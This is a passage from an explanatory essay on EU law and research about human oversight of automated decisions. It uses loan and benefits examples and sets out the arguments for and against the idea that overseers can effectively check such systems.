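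One law can help a company comply with the other. The AI Act requires the provider to supply instructions for use, which should contain much of what the bank needs to explain a refusal. The Act leaves people's GDPR rights intact, and its preamble expressly includes those against solely automated decisions. But it gives little guidance on how to combine the two sets of duties in practice. In 2025 the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate, announced that they would write joint guidelines on this.

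Lazcoz and de Hert would bring the two laws closer together. In their view, an individual right to human intervention reveals little about whether the intervention has any influence. They would rather treat it as part of the controller's accountability, so that the bank has to show evidence that its reviewers make a difference. They propose using the data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 of the GDPR already requires for high-risk processing and which the bank would update for as long as it uses the system. This resembles the AI Act, which places continuing duties on companies instead of relying on individuals to complain. But the GDPR does not generally oblige companies to publish the assessment, and an unpublished assessment would be a poor substitute for the individual right.

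### One refused loan under both laws

Suppose both laws apply, and Marta, a translator, asks a bank for a €15,000 car loan in January 2028. The bank's new scoring system gives her 43 points out of 100, below the minimum of 50, and she receives a refusal within seconds.

Under the GDPR, the bank needs an exception, and it relies on the contract Marta was applying for. When it collected her data, it had to tell her that software would make the decision, and roughly how. Marta asks why she failed. The bank replies that she lost most of the points because of three missed payments and would have passed without them. But Marta has never missed a payment, and the three on her file belong to another customer with the same name. She asks for human intervention and sends her bank statements. A loan officer compares them with the file, sees the mistake and approves the loan. If the bank had ignored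 her, she could have complained to the data protection authority or gone to court, and the bank would have risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act required the software firm and the bank to arrange for human oversight before Marta applied, but it doesn't require an officer to open her file. If the bank breaches its duties, she can complain to the authority that supervises the Act, but she can't demand under Article 14 that anyone look at her case again.

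On the other hand, the AI Act may help people who never complain. If the overseers examine a sample of refusals, they may notice that the system confuses customers who share a name, and the firm can then correct the system. Marta's request under the GDPR corrects only her own refusal. Another 30 people with common names may have accepted theirs, and the system will go on refusing people like them unless the officer passes on what she has found.

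### How a reviewer can remove the right to contest

Now suppose the bank has an officer examine each application before the answer goes out. She reads Marta's file carefully, takes the score into account and refuses the loan. Because the officer's involvement is meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Marta therefore has no right under that article to give her side of the story or contest the refusal. She probably also loses the right to learn the logic behind the score, because Article 15(1)(h) guarantees this only for decisions that Article 22 covers. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the GDPR also gives people no right to know about or contact the human whose involvement takes a decision outside Article 22.

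A bank might let software reject applicants with the lowest scores and send the middle band to an officer. An applicant the software refused at 30 points could then insist that a person reconsider, but one the officer refused at 55 points could not, despite the higher score.

This rule has a reasonable defence, though it works better for errors of judgement than for errors in the data. Article 22 protects people from purely mechanical decisions, and Marta did not receive one. Bank customers had no general right to contest a refusal when officers worked with paper files, and it isn't obvious why an officer's use of a score should create one. But even a careful officer will accept the false record of missed payments. Only Marta knows it is wrong, and nobody has asked her, so the officer's review before the decision doesn't remove the need to talk to her afterwards.

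Marta loses less than it first appears, partly because she keeps these rights if a person merely rubber-stamps the decision. If the score came from an outside agency and largely determined the outcome, she can also invoke the SCHUFA ruling against the agency. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the rest of the GDPR still applies to decisions in which people take part. Marta can see the data the bank holds about her and have the missed payments removed, but she cannot use the GDPR to make the bank decide again with the corrected data. The bank may also still need an impact assessment, since the relevant part of Article 35 is not limited to solely automated decisions.

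Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap. When a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for systems in critical infrastructure, the affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not have to be solely automated, so Marta can demand an explanation even though the officer was involved. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides this right.

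So Marta can find out that the missed payments counted against her, which she needs to know to have them corrected. Article 86 restores the explanation she lost when the officer joined the process, but not her right to contest the decision. It gives her no right to a hearing, a second review or a new decision.

It is also unclear when she can start to use this right. The July 2026 amendment postponed the duties in the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is outside that chapter, so its original starting date of 2 August 2026 still seems to apply. But the rules that classify a scoring system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so a bank could argue that until December 2027 there are no listed high-risk systems to which the right could apply.

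Other EU laws close the gap more fully for some groups. The consumer credit directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing, even if an officer also took part. A consumer can ask for an explanation, give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive would therefore protect Marta if she were borrowing to buy the car for private use, but not if she were borrowing for her translation business. The platform work directive of 2024 gives delivery riders and other platform workers a similar right to a review of important decisions that software has taken or supported. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

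A job applicant rejected by a recruiter who used a ranking system generally has no such right. She can ask for an explanation under Article 86 once it applies, and she can sue if she suspects discrimination. The two directives suggest a simple remedy, a right to a review whenever software has materially contributed to the decision. Employers would then gain nothing by adding a nominal reviewer.

### The proposed change to Article 22

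The reform now under discussion concerns a different problem, the uncertainty about when a company may automate decisions at all. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule allowing them under certain conditions, and to clarify when a decision is "necessary" for a contract.

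The second change matters more to a bank. If "necessary" means there is no less intrusive way to reach the decision, a bank that could hire enough officers may be unable to rely on this exception. Under the Commission's proposal, the bank could automate the decision even if a person could make it. The applicant would keep her rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the result.

The first change met opposition in the Council, which represents the member states. An early Council compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. EDRi welcomed this but still recommended, in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), that legislators reject the whole package.

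The Council kept the idea behind the second change. The preamble to a presidency draft of 21 May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It also states that a company may automate a decision that a human could take, but should choose the least intrusive automated method if several would work equally well. A preamble guides the courts but cannot override the article, so how much this clarification matters depends on the wording of Article 22(2).

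As a side effect, it could let more of a bank's applicants keep the right to contest a refusal. A bank that isn't sure whether its automated refusals count as necessary has a reason to add a human reviewer so that Article 22 no longer applies, and it would have less reason to do so if the law clearly allowed the automation. But fewer applicants would then have a person consider their application before the bank refused it.

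The member states needed several attempts to agree. By June 2026 the presidency had presented five compromise texts, and the draft mandate in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would have amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, reported that the item then came off the ambassadors' agenda and passed to the Irish presidency. The ambassadors failed to adopt another compromise on 7 October but agreed on a mandate on 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the mandate as a 179-page text whose last revisions included stronger protection for trade secrets.

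The May draft shows the direction of the Council's changes to Article 22, but it is not the Council's final position, because the presidency revised the package several times before October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists the main points on the GDPR as the definition of personal data, the training of AI models and the use of biometric data to verify people's identity, and does not include automated decisions among them.

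Parliament had not adopted a position by 25 October 2026. Two of its committees had a draft report, and members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. The Council cannot begin negotiations until Parliament adopts one, although the heads of government had called for an agreement before the end of the year. Until both institutions adopt a final text, the 2016 wording of Article 22 applies, as the CJEU interpreted it in SCHUFA.

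## The case for requiring human oversight

Marta got her loan because an officer compared her bank statements with the file and saw that the missed payments belonged to somebody else. Supporters of human oversight want people to be able to catch such errors. They also argue that nobody should be treated as a mere object of a machine's decision, that someone must be accountable for the decision, and that people accept decisions more readily when they can reach a person.

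Only the argument about errors depends directly on the reviewer's accuracy. The other arguments can hold even if she makes as many mistakes as the software, though each requires something else of her. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a regulator might want a person to play in an automated process, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity and carrying responsibility. Not all of these roles are meant to improve accuracy, and a regulator may accept somewhat worse performance to serve another value.

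### Errors that designers did not foresee

Designers can only prepare a system for situations they think of. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that assumes patients can have blood transfusions when it estimates the risk of a medical treatment. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows this can adjust the estimate. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a student whose marks are consistently poor. A teacher who talks to the student may learn that he is looking after his siblings, and can then extend his deadlines. In both examples, the software may work as designed but lack data that is important to the decision.

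The unemployment agency in the US state of Michigan shows what can happen without a human reviewer. Its software, called MIDAS, flagged people for benefit fraud and sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody checked. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

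These figures support human review less strongly than they seem to. The agency may have sent its reviewers a different mix of cases, so the review may not explain the whole difference. Even with a reviewer, almost half of the accusations were false. The argument about errors depends on how often reviewers are right when they overrule the system, which researchers can test.

### Dignity

The dignity argument is older than modern AI. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces the EU's rule on automated decisions to a French law of 1978. The European Commission proposed such a rule for the whole EU in 1990 to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It feared that powerful institutions would judge a person solely by his "data shadow", the picture of him in their records. Bygrave argues that the insult of being judged by a machine might, at least in some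 circumstances, be a significant effect in its own right.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the argument. In the strong form, a human decision-maker shows respect for the person affected simply by being human. In the weak form, the decision-maker matters because of what she does, such as taking individual circumstances into account or letting the person contest the decision. The weak form depends partly on her skill, because a hearing is of little use if she misunderstands what the person tells her.

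The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), defends a case for human oversight that holds even if an AI system always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She argues that someone who receives a life sentence, or whose insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for that particular life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. She thinks judges and doctors who hand such decisions to a machine also diminish their own dignity, because they give up a responsibility they owe to others. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the philosopher John Tasioulas similarly argues that people value trial by their peers and democratic self-government even if a legal expert or a benevolent dictator would decide better.

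Not everyone accepts the dignity argument. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Crootof and colleagues quote, calls the strong view "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". A claimant who needs her benefit to pay the rent might well prefer a correct decision by software to a respectful but wrong one by a person. The argument is therefore easiest to accept where software and a person would decide equally well, because having a person decide then doesn't reduce accuracy. Supporters also disagree about which decisions it covers. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) calls for a person in all consequential decisions about people's rights and well-being, including those on credit and employment. Susienka argues more narrowly that people are entitled to have a person decide some cases where the stakes are high, and wants public debate to settle which.

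Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a human decision-maker more than a human overseer. An officer who monitors automated refusals doesn't bear the moral weight of those she never reads. The argument therefore fits the GDPR's right to human intervention better than the AI Act's duty of human oversight. It also has little bearing on self-driving cars, which Susienka treats as a separate problem because people often cannot retake control in time and because her argument concerns duties that arise from particular relationships, such as a doctor's duty to a patient.

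### Accountability

An AI system has no legal personality. It cannot compensate anyone, and the prospect of a penalty doesn't deter it. Corrêa and colleagues argue that human oversight helps assign responsibility to someone who can be held to it. When the Commission drafted the original rule, it also warned, in a passage Bygrave quotes, that a computer's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate "his own responsibilities".

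The accountability argument for oversight requires a person to have had real control over a decision, but not to be accurate, since she can answer for a decision that turns out to be wrong. Crootof and colleagues consider it legitimate to hold a person responsible if she had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise she may take the blame for something she could not have prevented. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that failures in such arrangements are often outside the person's control, and warns lawmakers against making scapegoats.

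Companies can also be liable without any overseer. Under the GDPR, a bank is responsible for its automated refusals whether or not an officer has seen them, so a refused applicant can sue the bank rather than an individual. But an overseer can tell the applicant why the bank considers the decision right, and change it if the reasons don't hold up.

### Acceptance

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that people accept decisions more readily when a person takes part. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in the UK about AI systems that process permit applications, including those for immigration visas. They used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a system at once to measure how much each one matters. More human involvement made people more willing to accept the technology. But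 cost and accuracy mattered more to them than human involvement, according to *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, the University of Exeter's summary of the study.

Perceived fairness also depends on the kind of decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018 US experiment in which participants considered algorithms about as fair as people at mechanical tasks such as scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating employees.

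This is the weakest of the four arguments on its own. Acceptance depends on what people believe about the reviewer, so a company could win acceptance with a reviewer who approves everything. Crootof and colleagues note that a person can make a decision look more legitimate even if the reasons she gives are inaccurate. Supporters therefore need one of the other arguments to show that the reviewer deserves the public's trust.

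### When oversight can work

Supporters accept that human oversight often fails, but they attribute the failures to bad arrangements and argue that oversight can work when it is arranged well. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out what a good arrangement requires. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

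Suppose Nadia is a caseworker in a benefits office. Every day, an AI system compares claimants' declarations with tax records and proposes to stop 60 housing benefit payments. She has seven hours to review the proposals, or seven minutes each.

**Causal power** means that Nadia can change what happens. She has it if she can keep a payment going, but not if the payment stops before she opens the file or the system reverses her correction overnight. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options".

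**Epistemic access** means that she knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. She needs to see the tax record and the claimant's declaration, not just a screen that shows "income mismatch". She also needs to know the system's typical mistakes, which might include counting two full wages when someone changes jobs mid-month. She doesn't need to understand every detail of the software.

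**Self-control** means she can decide on an action and carry it through. By the fiftieth file, she may lack it because she is too tired to concentrate. She also lacks it, however hard she tries, if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

A caseworker has **fitting intentions** if she wants to prevent wrongful decisions while giving proper weight to other interests, such as the careful use of public money. An office that rewards caseworkers for the number of payments they stop gives her a reason to want something else. A caseworker who is prejudiced against some claimants could even use her power to harm them.

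Nadia must meet all four conditions. Even a well-informed and well-meaning caseworker achieves nothing if her corrections have no effect. Each condition is a matter of degree. How much is enough depends on the task, and Sterz and colleagues do not set a threshold.

They also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. This connects effectiveness with accountability. If the office gives Nadia seven minutes and half the file, it cannot expect her to prevent a family's missed rent or fairly blame her for it.

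Article 14 of the AI Act has two gaps when measured against these conditions. The powers to override and stop a system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirements to understand the system and interpret its output correspond to epistemic access. But the Act contains little about the overseer's intentions, and Sterz and colleagues point out that the list in Article 14(4) omits the system's input. Nadia needs to see that input when the system counts two wages for one month.

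The evidence that good oversight arrangements work is mixed. According to Sterz and colleagues, training overseers and showing them how confident the system is have helped in some studies, but not consistently. They describe a more promising method, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The system decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when their choice was restricted this way. Nadia could then spend her time on doubtful cases, but she would never see the double wages if the system was confident about them.

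The supporters' reply could also become impossible to refute, because whenever oversight fails, someone can say afterwards that one of the four conditions was missing. The reply can be tested only if an organisation checks the conditions in advance and then measures whether its overseers catch errors.

### The Supervisor's recommendations

In its September 2025 TechDispatch, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopts the four conditions. It calls the third condition "agency" and puts more weight on the overseer's freedom to overrule the system without fear of her employer.

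The report begins with twelve flawed assumptions. Two concern the technology: that systems will operate only in the conditions their designers expected, and that they will hand unusual cases to a person. Three concern the overseers: that they know what to do, are able to do it, and have fitting intentions. The remaining seven concern how people and systems work together:

- The system's output does not influence human judgement.
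- A decision is no longer automated once a person supervises the system.
- Overseers have the authority to overrule it.
- They have suitable controls for doing so.
- People and machines work better together than alone.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings.

The EDPS illustrates these with failures such as Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018, Poland's profiling of jobseekers and Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments.

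Most of the organisational measures it recommends are ordinary good management. Nadia's office should give her stable working conditions, enough time for each case, and training that includes examples of the system's past errors. The office should also tell her when to intervene and not penalise her for doing so. If she misses an error, it should check its procedures and software for causes before blaming her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also treats oversight as mainly a problem of organisation, with screen design second. It adds that when an employer measures how many cases someone completes, overruling the system should not harm that person's career.

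The EDPS wants decisions that overseers can understand and interfaces that encourage them to think. For high-stakes decisions, it sees clear advantages in models simple enough to follow, such as decision trees, which reach a result through a series of explicit tests. Explanations of more complex models can help, but they can also lead overseers to trust a system too much.

The EDPS also recommends checks on the overseers themselves. External auditors should examine how often overseers simply follow the system. Two people can review an important case, one after the other or independently at the same time. The office can plant test cases, much as airport scanners show security staff images of fictional threats to keep them alert. It should also collect feedback from claimants, who may notice errors that nobody in the office can see. The EDPS takes a broader proposal from the legal scholar Johann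 Laux, to "institutionalise distrust" by designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be mistaken or biased. For example, an organisation would rotate overseers, have several people decide together and publish tests of how well they perform.

All this costs money. If Nadia's office allowed 20 minutes for each case instead of seven, it would need almost three caseworkers for the same 60 files, and almost six if two people reviewed every file independently. The EDPS accepts that overseers may review only a sample when volumes are high, but warns that errors in the other cases may then go unnoticed.

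The EDPS also concedes that human oversight cannot make up for a defective system. If the system counted double wages in 20 of Nadia's 60 daily cases, the office should repair it rather than rely on her to find the same mistake 20 times a day. Overseers may miss subtler defects, and some harm happens before they can act, as when police search someone a system has misidentified. Relying on people as the last safeguard can also make a faulty system look acceptable. The EDPS therefore wants other safeguards alongside oversight, such as public evaluation and approval before an organisation uses a system. It also wants lawmakers to prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights, and it would reject emotion recognition in recruitment even under human oversight.

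## The case that some systems cannot be effectively overseen

Supporters of human oversight blame its failures on bad arrangements, such as giving a reviewer only seven minutes and half the file. Critics reply that no arrangement would be good enough for some systems, because the same qualities that make them worth buying also prevent a person from checking them effectively.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), before most of the technology it now concerns existed. She observed that engineers install an automatic control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it works. The computer decides faster, considers more factors and applies its criteria more precisely than the operator, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its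 rules. At most, the operator can judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate for the task, the operator's sense of what is acceptable is a poor guide, and Bainbridge called monitoring the computer "an impossible task".

The EDPS quotes this passage in its report on human oversight but leaves out the sentence about inadequate human judgement. The omission makes Bainbridge's claim seem broader than it was, as if nobody could monitor a computer. If a plant automates a task just to save labour, operators who do that task well may still be able to tell good decisions from bad ones.

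### The argument in six steps

1. Organisations install some systems because they decide faster than people, handle more cases or judge better.
2. A person can effectively review outputs case by case only if she has enough time to act on each one, enough working hours for all of them, and enough knowledge to tell wrong ones from right ones.
3. Some systems have such a large advantage that reviewers lack at least one of these, however well the organisation trains and supports them.
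4. So nobody can effectively review the outputs of those systems case by case.
5. If nobody can do that, nobody can effectively oversee the system.
6. So nobody can effectively oversee those systems.

Step 3 is a factual claim that may be true of some systems and not others. Step 5 generalizes from single outputs to the whole system, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is justified.

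### Time

A reviewer has to prevent the harm before it happens:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm*

Suppose a valve sticks in a chemical plant and the pressure becomes dangerous 40 seconds later. An operator who needs 10 seconds to notice, 20 to work out what is wrong and 5 to open another valve acts with 5 seconds to spare. If the pressure becomes dangerous after only 20 seconds, she acts 15 seconds too late.

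Automation can increase the time an operator needs to respond and reduce the time available. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only watched the automatic controls has to build that understanding during the emergency. The controls may also hide a fault by compensating for it until they no longer can, which leaves less time to respond once the fault becomes visible.

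Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people stop watching a display effectively after about 30 minutes if it rarely changes. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Plants have tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

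The time condition matters most when a decision cannot wait, as when a car must brake in an emergency before anyone could approve it. A bank, by contrast, can hold a refusal letter overnight for someone to review. Experiments can test whether a driver can respond to a take-over request in time.

### Volume

The staff must have enough hours for all the cases:

*number of cases × minutes per case ≤ available staff minutes*

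Nadia, the benefits caseworker, barely meets this condition, because 60 cases at seven minutes each fill her seven-hour day. A bank that screens 2 million card payments a day falls far short of it, because at half a minute per payment it would need about 16,700 hours of work a day, or nearly 2,400 people on seven-hour shifts.

Whether people can review every case depends on what counts as a case. If a bank's system blocks 2,000 of 2 million payments as suspicious, three people can review the blocked ones. But nobody would look at the other 1,998,000, which include every fraud the system missed. A company can therefore truthfully claim that its staff review "all alerts" even if they review only a very small share of its system's decisions.

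### Knowledge

The reviewer must prevent more harm by overruling the system than she causes:

*p × B > (1 − p) × C*

Here *p* is the share of her overrulings that are right, *B* is the harm she prevents by correcting a wrong output, and *C* is the harm she does by changing a right one. If the two harms are equal, she has to be right more than half the time, as the loan officer did.

The two kinds of mistake often aren't equally harmful. If wrongly stopping a family's housing benefit does five times as much harm as wrongly continuing it, Nadia reduces harm by restoring payments as long as she is right in more than one case in six. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can therefore be useful if she concentrates on its more harmful mistakes, and Bainbridge's irony does not by itself prove that review is pointless. But Nadia still needs some ability to recognise a wrongful stop. In-Mind's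 *Human oversight of AI* describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI tool to write treatment plans. One applies the plans automatically, while the other has doctors review and possibly adapt them. The second hospital is safer only if its doctors can tell which plans need changing.

Reviewers can also lose this ability. Bainbridge pointed out that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had acquired by running them manually, which their successors would not have. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes the same point about AI, which now does the work that used to keep its overseers in practice. A hospital might meet the knowledge condition in the year it buys a system and fail it ten years later. Simulator training helps, but Bainbridge suspected that operators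 of the most reliable systems would need the most of it, because they so rarely have to step in.

### Why one failure is enough

Oversight fails if any one of these three conditions is not met, however well the other two are. An expert with no other work still cannot stop a pressure rise that takes less time than she needs to notice it. If the same expert had to check 2 million payments, she would see only a few hundred of them. A reviewer with a single case and unlimited time is only guessing if she cannot tell a good treatment plan from a bad one.

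Organisations may also meet one condition by undermining another. If Nadia's office doubles her cases and halves the minutes for each, she can still review them all in the same total time, but she will recognise fewer errors. The time allotted to each case therefore has to be enough for her to judge it properly.

Meeting all three conditions does not guarantee good review either. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that also requires clinicians to have the authority to challenge a recommendation and a practical way to intervene. But a hospital can grant authority by changing its rules, and it can usually buy better controls. Critics focus on time, volume and knowledge because an organisation may be unable to fix problems with these at all.

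### How far the critics go

In *The illusion of human supervision*, De Lemos Campos applies the argument to autonomous vehicles. When a machine handles most of a task correctly, its operators gradually disengage, lose track of the situation and may react too late when it fails. De Lemos Campos attributes this to how attention works, not to laziness, and concludes that a person overseeing such a vehicle is "set up to fail".

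The legal part of this argument is weaker than the psychological part. De Lemos Campos takes "effectively overseen" in Article 14 to mean constant supervision, which the text does not require, and cars mostly fall under vehicle law anyway. The point about attention doesn't depend on that reading and applies whenever a person watches a reliable machine and has seconds to correct it. It does not apply to a car that never needs the person.

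*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) asks how a provider can meet Article 14 with an application "explicitly built to provide economic efficiency by autonomous decision-making". A lender that buys software to avoid paying people to read loan applications loses that saving if it has to pay people to read them anyway. Oversight in this case conflicts with profit but is not impossible, because the lender could still hire the readers.

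Griesel and Matschak also consider it practically impossible for a user to understand and reconstruct every unusual case that a complex system might get wrong, especially if the system keeps learning. Software that explains an output often works by fitting a simpler model to the complex one, and people may then believe they understand the system when they understand only the approximation. In their draft, submitted in April 2024 before the EU adopted the Act, they trace how legislators lowered the requirement in response to such difficulties. The Commission had proposed that overseers fully understand a system's capacities and limitations, but the negotiators agreed to require only a proper understanding of the relevant ones. A recruiter can meet that standard by knowing that a ranking system is unreliable for applicants with foreign degrees, even if she couldn't say how it scored any one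 of them.

In *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, an editorial for a biotechnology journal, Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller (2025) reach the most cautious conclusion. They argue that the complexity of large neural networks and generative AI undermines people's ability to understand these systems and make decisions about them. "Complete oversight", they write, may no longer be viable in certain contexts. But they also believe that well-placed human interventions and trustworthy design can preserve accountability and safety. They therefore accept something close to step 4 of the argument and reject step 6. Their conclusion is a judgement about the field, and the editorial contains no new measurements.

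### What "impossible" can mean

Some kinds of oversight are impossible for a person, whatever money, staff or training is available. Bainbridge's example is a failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning, as can happen in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. Adding a second operator would not help, because they would react no faster than the first.

An operator cannot fairly call a system impossible to oversee because of its speed if the operator chose that speed. Bainbridge noted that if a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. An online marketplace that bans sellers automatically, for example, could delay every ban by a day so that an employee can review it. The operators of a nuclear reactor don't have that option during a fault, because physics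 sets the pace.

Other oversight is possible but too expensive. The bank could hire 2,400 people to look at card payments, but whether it should depends on whether the reviews would prevent more damage than they cost. Suppose a review costs €5, the system is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, and each error does €1,000 of damage. If the reviewer catches half of these errors without adding new ones, a review prevents €10 of damage on average and is worth its price. If the system is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, the same review prevents 50 cents of damage, and the bank would do better to spend the money on improving its software. The bank pays for the review while its customers may bear much of the damage, so the bank's view of what is affordable shouldn't be decisive.

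Often only one form of oversight is impossible. The bank cannot review every payment, but it can respond to customers who complain. If 100 of the 2,000 people whose payments it blocked ask for a review, and each review takes four minutes, one employee can handle them in a day. High volume is therefore a much stronger argument against reviewing every output than against human intervention on request, which the GDPR guarantees in some cases. However, review on request misses errors that the affected people never discover.

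### From single outputs to the whole system

An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, too fast for anyone to review the decision. Airbags are still under human control because engineers crash-test them, authorities approve the car model, and manufacturers recall faulty ones. So step 5 is false as a general rule. But airbags are an easy case because they do one thing in conditions that engineers can reproduce. A system that ranks people or drives through a city will meet situations that nobody tested.

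The three conditions still apply, in a different form, when people try to control such a system as a whole. Volume is much less of a problem, because an auditor can check a random sample. If she examines 3,000 decisions and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the system errs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cases, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. This holds whether the system has made 100,000 or 100 million decisions.

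Periodic audits must catch errors before the total harm becomes unacceptable. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong will have harmed about 3,000 people by the time of a monthly audit. More frequent audits reduce that number, but they offer little protection if a single error could be catastrophic. The first such error may come before any audit, and a sample of 3,000 cases is unlikely to include an event that happens once in 10 million.

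The knowledge condition changes least, because an auditor who cannot recognise a wrong output cannot count wrong outputs either. Sometimes events reveal the error, as when a car crashes or a borrower defaults. But if a court follows a system's advice to keep someone in custody, nobody learns whether that person would have offended after release. Speed and scale alone don't put a system beyond control, so Step 5 is most plausible for systems whose errors people cannot recognise either at the time or afterwards.

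The wording of the Act doesn't fully support step 5 either. Article 14 does not require a person to review each output, and Griesel and Matschak add that it leaves open whether oversight must happen in real time. But people must be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and an audit of last month's decisions does not let them do that.

### Exempt, forbid or control by other means

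People who accept that case-by-case review fails for some systems draw three conclusions. One is that those systems should be exempt from the oversight requirement. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a narrow exemption, under which overseers would not need the power to stop a system if their interference would increase the risks or harm its performance. The final text omits this exemption and requires only that the system stop in a safe state. Griesel and Matschak regret the omission because some medical decisions demand more precision or speed than people can manage.

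*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief from the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, argues that the Act should rely on people to monitor AI only when this is effective. Walter wants lawmakers to acknowledge in Article 14 that people often have difficulty judging algorithmic recommendations, and he wants regulators to test, for every high-risk application, whether oversight prevents harm. In The Parliament Magazine, he adds that it may not always be possible to make oversight work. A test would show which systems should be exempt from oversight. But if an exemption came with no other duties, a provider could escape oversight by making its product faster or harder to understand.

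Others would ban systems that people cannot control. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, cites an appeal by well-known scientists, business founders and politicians to ban offensive autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. A ban is easiest to defend for these weapons, because a mistake kills people and nobody can undo it. A general ban on systems that people cannot control would forbid too much, including airbags and any system that acts too fast for people to review but makes fewer dangerous errors than they do.

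Bainbridge proposed a more selective rule. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. If the process can safely wait several minutes, an operator can work out what to do. If it fails within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If no such response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. On this view, when people are too slow to intervene, the plant needs better automatic protection, and a ban is justified only if that protection is not good enough.

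The remaining conclusion is control by other means. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* argues that people and institutions should stay ultimately in control of automated driving, "though not necessarily directly". It sets two conditions: the system must behave according to the relevant reasons of the people concerned (tracking), and it must be possible to connect any dangerous event to a human actor (tracing). A car that drives fast past a school because its software gives too much weight to journey time fails the tracking condition, even if somebody is sitting at the wheel.

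*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that people need not review an AI agent's every action or understand its every internal computation if automated checks and limited permissions keep its activity within bounds they can assess. An agent that pays invoices might settle anything under €500 by itself and need a person's approval above that. The reviewer then has fewer cases to check and can focus on the payments that could do the most damage. Gaube and colleagues expect that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact, and that such systems may also need the kind of advance limits that Baum and Laux describe.

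It is less clear how far a provider may substitute such controls for oversight. According to Griesel and Matschak, the expert group behind the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines thought intensive testing could compensate for weaker human supervision. But a high-risk system must meet all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems, and Griesel and Matschak could not establish from the text whether a provider that exceeds the testing requirements may do less on oversight.

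## The case that oversight rules give false assurance

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring oversight of a system nobody can effectively oversee is harmful, not just useless. An agency that promises a human check can win acceptance for software it could not otherwise defend, and if the software fails, the agency's leaders can blame the person who was supposed to check it.

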